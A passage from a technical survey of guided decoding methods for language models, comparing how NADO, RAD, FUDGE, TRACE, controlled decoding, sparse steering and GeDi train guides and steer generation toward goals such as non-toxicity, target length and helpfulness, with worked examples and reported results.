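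Meng and colleagues tested NADO on CommonGen, where a model must write a plausible sentence containing a given set of words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for the task and froze it as the base model. NADO raised the share of required words that appeared from 87.0% to 97.1%, and BLEU from 23.5 to 30.8. In a harder version, the base model didn't receive the required words, so only the guide could introduce them, and the share rose from 8.5% to 96.1%. In the standard version, human raters gave NADO's sentences 2.47 out of 3 overall, compared with 2.37 for a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and 2.56 for sentences written by people.

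The NADO paper also repeated FUDGE's translation experiment, using Marian before it was fine-tuned. NADO's best BLEU score was 21.04, with a formality score of 0.53, compared with 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. The paper attributes the improvement to the source of the training texts. FUDGE multiplies two probabilities estimated from different kinds of text, Marian's translations and posts on Yahoo Answers, while NADO's guide learned from 80,000 of Marian's translations.

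This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the two methods. NADO's guide shares Marian's encoder, which processes the Spanish sentence, so it can use the source text when it scores an English prefix, while FUDGE's guide receives only the English. NADO's guide also has a different architecture and the consistency penalty, and its training samples are translations of the same kind of conversation as the test sentences. Any of these differences could have contributed to the three extra BLEU points.

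### RAD: numerical labels and a guide that reuses its work

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, extends training on prefixes to labels between 0 and 1, such as the share of people who called a comment toxic. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used GPT-2 Small as the guide and replaced its output layer with one that returns a single number. For a text of l tokens with the label r̂, the training loss is

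L = Σ_t t · (r_t − r̂)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the guide's score after t tokens. The factor t gives late prefixes more weight, since they contain more evidence about the label. In a text of 20 tokens, the last 10 positions account for 74% of the total weight.

RAD's score for a prefix estimates the average reward of the training texts that start with that prefix, because this average minimizes the squared error. The position weight doesn't change this target, because it is the same for all of those texts. Dividing by the sum of the positions changes the target slightly, because short texts then count for more than long ones.

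During decoding, RAD keeps the k most likely tokens and adds each one's score, multiplied by a guidance weight β, to its logit. This is the average-reward rule, so RAD differs from the exact rule even if its scores are perfect. RAD's adjustment also depends on the difference between two candidates' scores, whereas FUDGE's depends on their ratio. With β = 50, a candidate that scores 0.1 higher than another has its relative probability multiplied by e⁵, or about 150, whether the scores are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8. FUDGE would double the relative probability in the first case and raise it by an eighth in the second.

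In a causal model such as GPT-2 Small, the internal state at each token depends only on that token and those before it. Adding a token leaves the earlier states unchanged, so RAD stores them and processes only the new candidate tokens. With 20 candidates at each of 100 positions, RAD processes 2,000 tokens in addition to the prompt. A guide that started again from the first generated token for every candidate would process 101,000.

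For detoxification, Deng and Raffel trained the guide on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity, then used it to steer GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They rescored most of the competing methods' outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective, but kept the published figures for Quark, which fine-tunes the language model with rewards.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
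|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.1 | 0.81 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.76 |

The toxicity scores support RAD's advantage over GeDi and DExperts, but the perplexities probably exaggerate it. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) lists the same perplexity for DExperts, 32.4, but lists 25.6 instead of 11.3 for unguided GPT-2 Large. The two figures for the unguided model must come from different settings, so the DExperts figure can be comparable with only one of them. The number of candidates, k, also affects perplexity. With β = 50, increasing k from 20 to 50 raised RAD's perplexity from 13.1 to 17.6 without changing its average maximum toxicity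 of 0.183.

In the sentiment experiment, the guide was trained on product and film reviews. GPT-2 Large had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone, which it never did without guidance. RAD produced positive continuations 52% of the time at a perplexity of 25.0, while DExperts managed 36% at 25.8. Stronger guidance raised RAD's rate to 64% and its perplexity to 39.2. Quark reached 47% with much more fluent text (perplexity 14.5), but its training had used the evaluation classifier. That classifier was trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews also included in RAD's training data, so it was not fully independent of RAD either.

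The same toxicity guide also worked on Meta's LLaMA models, though less well. With β = 200 and k = 20, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.197 for the 65-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.384 to 0.114 for GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suggest that this is because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from the guide's, which may distort the scores. LLaMA may also continue a prefix differently from the people whose comments were used to train the guide, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

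### When the training texts continue differently

A guide trained on human comments predicts how people would finish a text, rather than how the base model would, so it can steer the model away from insults that the model was unlikely to write. Suppose that commenters on a forum follow the second "you" in the example sentence with an insult 40% of the time, while the base model does so 9% of the time. A guide trained on the forum gives the prefix a politeness score of 0.61 instead of 0.87. If the base model is equally likely to write "you" or end the sentence politely, guidance lowers the probability of "you" to 39%, whereas the exact rule would lower it only to 48%.

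RAD's guides and FUDGE's formality guide have this problem in principle because they learned from human text. FUDGE's couplet and topic guides largely avoid it because they learned from texts by GPT2-Medium, the model they later steered. In *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a guide on completions by the frozen base model and argued that guides trained independently of the base model harm its fluency. Human raters found the texts produced with their method more relevant to the topic than FUDGE's in 53% of comparisons and less relevant in 32%. But FUDGE's topic guide had also learned from the base model's texts, so the source of the training data can't explain the difference in relevance. The two methods also used different definitions of a topic and different decoding settings.

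Changing the base model can introduce a mismatch. Yang and Klein say an advantage of FUDGE is that users can replace the base model with a larger one that has the same tokenisation. The guide will still run, but it will forecast the old model's continuations.

A classifier can also misjudge finished texts that differ from its training data, and then even a perfect forecast of its score would be misleading. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a toxicity classifier on comments from a news platform and applied it to GPT-3 text that human annotators had also labelled. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it found with the share of flagged texts that were toxic and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54 on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts. It was 0.16 on answers to template prompts, such as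 one asking for a professional's "hateful" statement in a heated conversation. F1 depends on how common toxic texts are, which may account for some of the gap. However, the classifier's probabilities were also further from the true frequencies on the template prompts, with an average error of 0.31 instead of 0.10.

They attribute such failures to misleading cues in the training data. If toxic comments on a forum contain more grammatical errors than civil ones, a classifier can learn to treat errors as a sign of toxicity. The classifier would then miss toxic texts from a language model that writes correct sentences. To test this, the researchers added errors to the toxic comments in the training set and to the non-toxic comments in the test set, an artificial and extreme reversal, and accuracy fell to 6%. They tested the classifier as a filter on complete texts, so the results don't show how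 well a classifier that guides generation would forecast toxicity from a prefix.

Guides trained on human text can still be useful with much newer models. In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE to make Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-72B speak simpler Japanese. They trained the guide on Japanese web pages to predict a sentence's difficulty level from its prefixes. Six students who conversed with the model understood 83.3% of its turns with the guide, 39.4% with a simple prompt asking for easy language, and 58.3% with either a detailed prompt or a method that wrote five replies and kept the easiest. The students rated the guided replies about as natural as those from the five-reply method, at 7.33 and 7.50 out of 10.

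With only 36 replies per method, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference from the simple prompt is large. The task may also favour this kind of guide, because a difficult word makes a sentence harder as soon as it appears, whatever follows. Much of the score therefore depends on text the guide can already process. The mismatch matters more for attributes that depend on how the text ends.

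FUDGE-style decoding was still in use in 2026. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system that lowers the probability of tokens that raise a clickbait score. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) replaces the trained prefix classifier with short Python programs that score prefixes for particular grammatical constructions. The programs need no labelled examples. The method also uses sequential Monte Carlo to work on several texts at once, whereas FUDGE follows only one.

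TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, calculates the forecast instead of learning it from labelled prefixes. They first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the base model. This much simpler model moves between a fixed number of hidden states and draws each token according to the current state. For each attribute, they then fit a classifier that gives every token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying the weights of its tokens. This classifier is simple enough that TRACE can add up its results exactly for every possible continuation under the hidden Markov model, without sampling any.

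TRACE reduced GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187. Weng and colleagues list 0.302 for FUDGE and 0.363 for GeDi, but they took most of the competing figures from earlier papers, which makes this comparison unreliable. Deng and Raffel, for example, got 0.242 for GeDi when they rescored its output. Weng and colleagues ran a fairer comparison themselves on Google's Gemma-2B, where TRACE reduced toxicity from 0.359 to 0.189 and fine-tuning with DPO reduced it to 0.222. Training the hidden Markov model on 10 million samples instead of 1 million improved TRACE's score only from 0.195 to 0.189, so imitating the base model's continuations more closely helped a little.

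Even a guide trained on the base model's own texts can encounter unfamiliar prefixes, because guidance leads the model to write things it would rarely write alone. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) identifies this as a major source of error and proposes training in rounds. In each round, the current guide steers the base model and the resulting texts train the next guide, so the training texts improve. But the guided model also writes the continuation of each prefix, so the unweighted average reward is no longer the base model's value function. NADO's weighting of guided samples corrects for this difference, but a few heavily weighted texts can dominate the training if the guided and unguided models differ greatly.

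## Value functions and the control of length: controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues at Google introduced controlled decoding (CD) in 2023 and presented it at ICML in 2024. CD uses a guide that estimates the value function, which is the average reward a partial text would receive if the base model completed it. The guide can be trained in two ways. CD-FUDGE labels every prefix of a sampled text with the reward of the full text, as FUDGE and RAD do. CD-Q labels each prefix with the average of the guide's own predictions for the possible next tokens. Both methods use the average-reward rule from the paper's Theorem 2.1 to convert the guide's scores into token probabilities.

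Length is the easiest attribute for testing such a guide because a program can count tokens without error. If guidance works poorly, the problem must be in the guide or the decoding rule, not the reward.

### A model that stops at random

Suppose that after every token, a base model stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes another token. Its texts average 10 tokens. Each token adds 0.05 to the reward, and the guidance weight λ is 1.

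Stopping earns nothing more. Continuing earns another 0.5 on average, because the model will write 10 more tokens on average, however many it has already written. The average-reward rule therefore multiplies the probability of continuing by e^0.5, or 1.65, and the stopping probability becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1.65) ≈ 0.063

This raises the mean length to 15.8 tokens. The exact rule uses the soft value instead, so the multiplier is the average of e^(0.05n), where n is the number of further tokens. A few very long continuations raise that average to 1.95. The stopping probability then falls to 0.054, and the mean length rises to 18.6 tokens.

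The two rules differ only in strength here. With a guidance weight of 1.34, the average-reward rule would multiply the probability of continuing by 1.95, as the exact rule does with a weight of 1, and the two would produce the same texts. Without this correction, the average-reward rule still scores 0.66 on the whole-text objective (reward minus KL divergence), compared with 0.67 for the exact rule and 0.50 for the base model. In the earlier choice between tokens A and B, a larger weight didn't help because the average-reward rule favored the wrong token. That never happens with a length reward of this kind, because both rules always favor continuing over stopping.

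With a fixed reward per token, the exact target distribution does not exist above a weight of about 2.1, because the exponentiated reward grows faster with length than the base model's probabilities shrink. Mudgal and colleagues assume that the reward has an upper limit, and their experiments use log(T/1024), where T is the number of tokens. This reward is 0 at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens and falls by 0.69 every time the length halves. Under the exact rule with a weight of 1, it multiplies each text's probability by a factor proportional to its length, which would raise the mean in the example from 10 tokens to 19.

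### Labels from a finished text or from the next prediction

To train a guide with CD-FUDGE, the base model writes one response to each prompt, and the guide minimises

½ · Σ_t (V(prefix_t) − r(text))²

where V is the guide's score. For most prefixes, the label is a poor estimate of the average reward. After the first token in the example, the final length averages 10 tokens, but its standard deviation is 9.5, so one sampled text might have 2 tokens and another 30.

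The guide still converges to the average, because the average minimises the squared error, as it does for RAD. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient from single completions equals, on average, the gradient from the true value function. Under standard assumptions about the loss, stochastic gradient descent therefore converges to the same solution as training on the true value function. The proof requires that the base model wrote the completions.

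An unbiased label can still be noisy. Estimating the mean length after a single prefix with a standard error of one token would take 90 completions. A guide is usually trained on one completion per prefix, so it has to average over similar prefixes instead.

CD-Q replaces the sampled reward with a calculated target:

target(prefix) = Σ_v p(v | prefix) · V(prefix + v)

Once the text has ended, the target is the actual reward. Suppose the example model has written 5 tokens, and the guide predicts a final reward of 0.25 if the text stops there and 0.75 if it continues. The target is then 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.70, which is the correct average. NADO uses the same relationship as a penalty alongside its ordinary labels, whereas CD-Q bases its whole training rule on it.

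This method, known as bootstrapping, avoids the randomness of relying on a single completion. It also allows training on texts from other sources, because the base model's probabilities are part of the target. But training needs constant access to those probabilities, and the targets are only as good as the guide's current predictions. If the guide starts with a score of 0 for every unfinished text, the first round of updates accounts only for texts that stop immediately. After ten rounds, the scores account for 65% of the possible endings, so they are still too low. Mudgal and colleagues cite a convergence proof for a modified version of this procedure, but not for CD-Q itself.

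Other researchers have kept the sampled labels but tried to improve the samples. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* draws several completions per prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe bootstrapping with neural networks as notoriously unstable. They let the guided model write the beginning of a text and the base model finish it. Their guide therefore learns from the kinds of prefixes that guidance produces, while its labels still reflect how the base model would continue.

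### Choosing a block at a time

A value function can also rank longer pieces of text. In blockwise selection, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the value function scores the prefix each would create, and decoding keeps the continuation with the highest score. This repeats until a chosen block ends the text. If M is as long as the whole response, the method becomes best-of-K with the value function providing the scores.

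For the same K, blockwise selection generates about as much text as best-of-K, but it can show the user the first M tokens as soon as it has chosen a block. Best-of-K has to finish all K responses first. Selecting repeatedly also has a stronger effect. The upper bound on the KL divergence is the best-of-K bound multiplied by the number of blocks:

KL ≤ (log K − (K − 1)/K) · ⌈L/M⌉

where L is the length of the response. With K = 6, the bound is 0.96 per block, or about 2.9 for three blocks. A single best-of-K selection needs K = 50 to reach the same figure.

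Like best-of-K, blockwise selection uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter. Random errors in the scores do more harm, because picking the highest of K scores favours blocks that the guide happens to overrate.

### Length, helpfulness and a change of base model

Mudgal and colleagues tested both training rules on Reddit conversations, with the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model and a fine-tuned copy of it as the guide. For length, adjusting every token with either guide gave longer responses at a given KL divergence than fine-tuning the base model with PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO, or IPO (a variant of DPO). Blockwise CD-Q did best among the guided methods. With K = 6, it produced responses about as long as those from best-of-K with K = 50, at a similar KL divergence.

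Blockwise CD-FUDGE did much worse, and the researchers suspect noise. When both guides predicted the length of complete responses, CD-FUDGE's predictions were far more scattered. This is surprising, because the label for a complete response is its exact length under both rules. One explanation is that the same network also had to fit contradictory labels for unfinished prefixes, which made its predictions for complete responses noisier. In principle, more training data should reduce the problem, because the labels are unbiased.

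The second experiment aimed to make responses helpful and harmless. It used a reward model trained on people's comparisons of chatbot responses, and measured how often a larger PaLM 2 model rated the guided response above the base model's. Adjusting every token was only slightly better than the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise selection improved results substantially with both guides, but neither guide matched best-of-K.

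The guides were less accurate than the reward model even on complete responses, which helps explain the shortfall. Mudgal and colleagues tested how well each predicted which of two responses people had preferred, using 1,500 held-out comparisons. The reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-Q 63.1% and CD-FUDGE 62.9%. Chance is 50%, so the guides lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over chance, even with no unfinished text to forecast. Best-of-K avoids this loss because it uses the reward model directly. The two training rules were about equally accurate, so CD-Q's advantage on length didn't carry over to a reward that is hard to learn. The researchers blame noisy training data.

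Shorter blocks also gave worse results. With shorter blocks, the guide chooses based on less text, and each additional choice adds to the KL divergence. The experiments used blocks of at most 32 tokens, because longer ones would lose the savings over best-of-K. In a third experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q did better than IPO but again did worse than best-of-K.

A separate guide has the advantage that it might still work with a new base model. Mudgal and colleagues attached their CD-Q guides, without retraining, to larger PaLM 2 models, and both the length guide and the helpfulness guide performed about as well as best-of-K. This is encouraging, but the models all belong to one family and probably continue a conversation in similar ways. It is also unclear why the helpfulness guide matched best-of-K on the new model but not on the original.

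Guidance also combined well with fine-tuning. On a base model fine-tuned with DPO, blockwise CD-Q with K = 8 achieved about the same balance of quality and KL divergence as it did with K = 32 before fine-tuning. But best-of-K worked just as well on the fine-tuned model when both methods used K = 4. For length, blockwise CD-Q beat DPO followed by best-of-K at every K tested. Users can also add scores from separate guides, for example to offset the extra length that a helpfulness guide tends to produce.

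### Hitting an exact length

Later work has tried to hit a chosen length rather than just make responses longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a guide to predict how much text remains. Their target for a prefix with n tokens remaining is −(1 − γⁿ), where γ is a constant just below 1. With γ = 0.997, the target is −0.26 for 100 remaining tokens and −0.95 for 1,000. Because the target never falls below −1, very long responses don't dominate the training loss.

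The guide learns from up to 16 completions per prompt, with the actual remaining length as the label. Zhang and colleagues also tried bootstrapped targets, but found that labels from complete texts worked best. This doesn't directly contradict the CD-Q result. Their bootstrapping used the guide's prediction after the one token the model had written, whereas CD-Q averages over every possible next token, which removes more of the noise. Zhang and colleagues also had more completions per prompt to average over.

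To write a response of exactly 300 tokens, for example, their method takes the 15 most likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length is closest to the number of tokens left. They tested this on tasks with target lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens. A response scores 100 if it matches the target exactly, 67 if it is 20% too long and 37 if it is 20% too short.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model | Responses or revisions | Average deviation | Score |
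|---|---|---|---|
| Length stated in the prompt | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Best-of-8, keeping the closest length | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Length guide | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision with the length guide | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

The commercial models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all scored below 54 when given only the prompt. The guide scored higher than best-of-8 but had a larger average deviation, probably because a few of its responses ran far too long, which the score penalises less heavily. In a separate test, raising the number of candidate tokens from 1 to 128 lifted the score from 29.3 to 72.1, since a larger set is more likely to include a token that leads to the right ending.

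A gentler version of the method makes tokens that lead to shorter responses more likely. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Zhang and colleagues compared this guidance with raising the logit of the token that ends the response. With responses averaging about 306 tokens, guidance solved 45.6% of the problems, while raising the logit solved 28.6%. The two methods would be equivalent in the example of the model that stops at random, because the only choice there is whether to stop. In a real model, the choice of words also affects the length of the solution, so guidance can favour words that lead to a shorter solution long before it ends.

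### Matching only the average score

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, reject the practice of labelling every prefix with the final reward. They call the usual loss token-level value matching (TVL):

TVL = (1/T) · Σ_t (V_t − R)²

where V_t is the guide's score after t tokens, R is the reward and T is the number of tokens. Their alternative, the aggregate value-matching loss (AVL), compares the reward only with the average score:

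AVL = ((1/T) · Σ_t V_t − R)²

They object that TVL gives every prefix of a text the same label, although some tokens contribute more to the outcome than others. They add that the value of a prefix is an average over many continuations, whereas the label comes from just one.

Both observations are correct, but they describe noise, not bias. Each prefix, or one like it, also occurs in texts with other rewards, and Mudgal and colleagues prove that the conflicting labels average out to the right value. Some evidence suggests that sharing a label across prefixes even helps. When Zhou and colleagues trained on all the prefixes after the point where the base model took over, instead of only the first, accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems rose from 80.5% to 82.3%.

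The loss that Hu and colleagues criticise is biased, but the bias comes from the factor 1/T. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing each text's loss by its length gives short completions more weight, which shifts the target for every prefix. In the example of the model that stops at random, a guide trained this way would predict a final length of 3.9 tokens after the first token instead of 10. The effect is smaller for rewards that depend less on length, and the CD-FUDGE loss avoids it by leaving out the factor. TVL and AVL share a second bias, which comes from the guide's training texts. These were taken from existing datasets, including responses by 17 language models, so even a perfect forecast would describe how those models continue a text.

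AVL removes the conflict between labels, but it no longer determines the score of each prefix. Suppose that every text in the choice between A and B has two tokens. Texts that begin with A earn 0.6, and those that begin with B earn 1 or 0, depending on the second token. AVL is zero if the guide gives B any score c and gives the complete texts that earn 1 and 0 scores of 2 − c and −c. It is also zero if the guide gives A any score d and gives the complete texts 1.2 − d. A guide could therefore fit the data perfectly and score either first token higher by any margin. The true averages are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, but a guide that returned them, along with the correct rewards for the complete texts, would have a loss above zero.

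The two losses are closely related:

TVL = AVL + the variance of the scores within the text

In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this for reinforcement learning, where an agent gets one reward after a long series of actions. They describe matching only the total as "ill-posed", because there are far fewer rewards than steps. Their method estimates the total from a random subset of the steps, which adds a penalty on the variance. The loss is equivalent to TVL when the subset is a single step, and to AVL when it includes every step. They found the penalty crucial to performance on simulated control tasks, which suggests that some setting between TVL and AVL might work for text too.

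An undetermined loss can also assign all the credit to the wrong tokens. *RUDDER* (2018), another method for delayed rewards, warns of "explaining away", in which later states get the credit for the reward and the actions that caused it get none. Under AVL, for instance, a guide could score every prefix 0 except the complete text. To prevent this, *RUDDER* has the model predict the final reward at every step and measures credit by the change between consecutive predictions, which is closer to TVL than to AVL.

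### What the aggregate loss learns in practice

A neural network's initial weights and the similarities between texts limit which of the possible solutions it learns when trained with AVL, so the result has to be tested. Hu and colleagues found that AVL scores varied much more within a response than TVL scores, which stayed nearly constant after the first few tokens. This is expected because AVL drops TVL's penalty on variance. But a correct value function's scores would also stay nearly constant if the first few words settled whether a response was good, for example by refusing a harmful request.

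To test whether the variation was meaningful, they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into responses and compared the scores there with those elsewhere. With Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and the phrase halfway through, AVL scores were 4.80 standard deviations lower at the phrase than elsewhere, and TVL scores were 1.28 lower. AVL also reacted more strongly to empty filler and repeated sentences, but TVL reacted more strongly when the phrase came first.

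These tests show that AVL produces a useful detector of bad passages, which is different from a forecast. Nonsense in the middle of a response lowers the quality of the whole text, so a correct forecast should drop at the phrase and stay low. The later words would then also have low scores, so the difference would be only 1 standard deviation with the phrase halfway through and about 1.7 with it three quarters of the way through. The TVL guide's results were 1.28 and 1.68. This doesn't prove that TVL forecasts well, but a guide that did would score lower on this test.

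AVL also did better in guided generation, which is a fairer test. Hu and colleagues used a reward model to score responses to 100 prompts from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and 100 from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. On HEx-PHI, Qwen3-1.7B scored −6.47 without guidance, 12.99 with TVL and 16.25 with AVL, so most of the improvement came from having a trained guide at all. On AlpacaEval, the corresponding scores were 1.81, 3.13 and 5.53. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B showed the same ranking on both sets. Part of AVL's advantage may come from stronger steering, because a guide whose scores differ more between candidate tokens has a larger effect on the text at the same guidance weight.

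### Intervening only where the base model is uncertain

The main proposal of Hu and colleagues is to use the guide at only some of the tokens. Before each token, their method, sparse inference-time alignment (SIA), computes the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution:

H = −Σ_v p(v | prefix) · log p(v | prefix)

Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. If the entropy is above a threshold, the guide rescores the 10 most likely tokens with the average-reward rule. Otherwise, the base model picks the token by itself.

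They compared this rule with intervening at random, only at the beginning of a response, after a sudden rise in entropy, or according to how far back the model's attention reached. The plain entropy rule worked best overall. Intervening only at the beginning was competitive for harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but not for ordinary instructions. The best entropy threshold was around 1.0 for all the models they examined. Harmful requests made the base models more uncertain, so the same threshold led to more interventions on those requests.

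In the full experiments, which added TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, performance usually peaked when the guide intervened at 20% to 80% of tokens. GPT-4o also rated a sample of the responses from 1 to 10:

| Base model | Prompts | No guidance | Developer's chat version | Guidance at every token | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | HEx-PHI | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
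| Qwen3-1.7B | AlpacaEval | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | HEx-PHI | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HEx-PHI | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

SIA did about as well as guidance at every token, and clearly better only for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval. These ratings are a useful check because the main judge is a reward model from the same Skywork series as the one that labelled the guide's training data.

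The guided Qwen3 models matched or beat Alibaba's fine-tuned chat versions, while the guided Llama model did much worse than Meta's. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the base models. Without guidance, the Llama models often repeated themselves or copied the prompt, whereas the Qwen3 models already wrote organised answers. A guide that chooses among 10 likely tokens can't help much if none of them leads to a good answer.

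In most settings, intervening at about 20% of tokens was enough to match best-of-8. But the trained guide, not the reward model, picked the best of the eight responses. AVL doesn't train the score of a complete text to equal its reward, so this best-of-8 was probably weaker than the best-of-K in the controlled decoding experiments.

The exact rule applies at every token, so with perfect soft values, skipping tokens could only lower the whole-text objective. The most likely reason sparse guidance helps is that the guide's scores contain errors, which do the most damage where the base model's choice was already well founded. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that a larger guidance weight often hurt when they steered every token but could help when they steered only the uncertain ones.

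Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule to reduce the slowdown from their length guide. Running the guide at every token made generation 4.55 times slower than unguided generation. When the guide skipped tokens with an entropy below 0.5, it ran at only 19.5% of tokens, and generation was 1.90 times slower.

However, entropy measures the base model's uncertainty, not how much the choice matters. In the sentence that can end in "saint", "legend" or "idiot", the entropy before the last word is 0.83, so with a threshold of 1.0 the guide would not intervene, and "idiot" would keep its 9% probability. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can greatly affect the rest of a text.

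## Small language models as guides: GeDi and DExperts

A guide can also be an ordinary language model. A model trained on positive film reviews gives "great" a higher probability than one trained on negative reviews, so comparing their predictions shows which words suit positive text. This takes only one pass through each model for the whole vocabulary, whereas FUDGE and RAD score each candidate token separately. GeDi and DExperts both use this comparison, but they turn it into guidance differently.

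### GeDi: one model with two labels

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", by putting a label such as "positive" or "negative" in front of each training text and fine-tuning GPT2-Medium to predict the tokens that followed. This produced a class-conditional language model, whose predictions depend on the label.

During decoding, the model processes the prefix twice, once after each label. If the two labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is positive when the next token is v:

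P(positive | prefix + v) = P(prefix + v | positive) / [P(prefix + v | positive) + P(prefix + v | negative)]

Each term on the right is a product of token probabilities. GeDi stores the products from earlier steps, so it only multiplies in the new token's probability.

The formula forecasts whether the finished text will be positive, even though nobody labelled any prefixes. A language model's probability for a prefix is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it, so the formula estimates what share of the training texts with that beginning are positive. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same thing, and both estimates can be inaccurate if the base model would continue the prefix differently from the training texts.

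Suppose the prefix is "It was a", the next word can only be "great", "dull" or "film", and the prefix is equally likely under both labels.

| | great | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Guide with the label "positive" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Guide with the label "negative" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Probability that the text is positive | 0.857 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| Base model guided by GeDi, weight 1 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

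The last row multiplies the base probabilities by the class probabilities and rescales the products. The guide gives "film" a high probability under both labels because it was trained on film reviews. Comparing the two labels almost cancels this preference, so the class probability is close to one half. If the guide wrote the text itself, it would tend to produce film reviews.

### Length, weight and filtering

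A product over many tokens soon favors one label heavily. If the text so far is 99 times as likely under the positive label, the class probabilities for the three words are 0.998, 0.934 and 0.991. Guidance then gives the words probabilities of 0.20, 0.29 and 0.51, almost the same as the base model's. Bayes' rule would justify this if the guide's probabilities were accurate, but small errors add up over a long prefix and make the guide overconfident.

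GeDi therefore divides each log-probability by the number of tokens so far, t, and multiplies it by a scale learned in training. Krause and colleagues found that this made generation more robust for texts of different lengths. Dividing by t also shrinks the effect of each new token. With a scale of 1 and a neutral prefix, the class probabilities at the 20th token would range only from 0.48 for "dull" to 0.52 for "great".

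To make up for this and strengthen the control, GeDi raises the class probability to a power ω:

q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) · P(positive | prefix + v)^ω

The GeDi experiments set ω to 30, a large value whose effect is moderate after the division by length. In the example, it gives "great", "dull" and "film" probabilities of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40 at the 20th token. Even if the earlier text were 99 times as likely under the positive label, the probabilities would be 0.51, 0.06 and 0.42, so guidance no longer stops working when the earlier text is already clearly positive. But the influence of a single token still falls as the text gets longer.

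GeDi then filters out some tokens entirely. It ranks the candidates by class probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose guided probabilities add up to at least 0.2. It also keeps any token with a class probability above 0.8, since there is little reason to remove one that almost certainly leads to the right class. In the example, "great" passes 0.2 by itself and no other word has a class probability above 0.8, so only "great" remains.

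In detoxification, the large exponent made some texts stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suspected that the guide could not classify a text as non-toxic with confidence until the text had ended. Suppose the guide puts the chance that a text is non-toxic at 0.95 if it stops now and 0.90 if it continues. Bayes' rule alone would favour stopping by a factor of only 1.06, but the 30th power raises this to a factor of 5.

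They fixed it by giving the non-toxic class a prior probability of about 0.88 instead of 0.5. In the same illustration, the two probabilities become 0.993 and 0.985, and the factor drops from 5 to 1.3. The higher prior also pushed more tokens over the 0.8 threshold, so they raised the threshold to 0.97 to keep the filter effective.

### Training the guide to classify as well as predict

Models that classify text by comparing its probability under different labels are often less accurate than ordinary classifiers trained on plenty of data. Krause and colleagues therefore combined two training losses:

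L = μ · L_g + (1 − μ) · L_d

L_g is the usual next-token loss, given the correct label. L_d is the negative log of the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the correct label, given the complete text. The mixing weight μ is 1 for purely generative training, and the GeDi experiments used 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity.

Adding the classification loss made the models better at classifying text but worse at predicting it. The loss helped most with news topics, where the guide learned to label a topic word placed before a text "true" or "false", depending on whether it matched the text. A separate classifier recognised the intended topic in 74% of the guided texts when μ was 0.8, compared with 61% when training was purely generative. The guide could also steer towards topics that were not labelled in its training data, such as "climate" or "cars", though this worked less well after long prompts.

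### From film reviews to books

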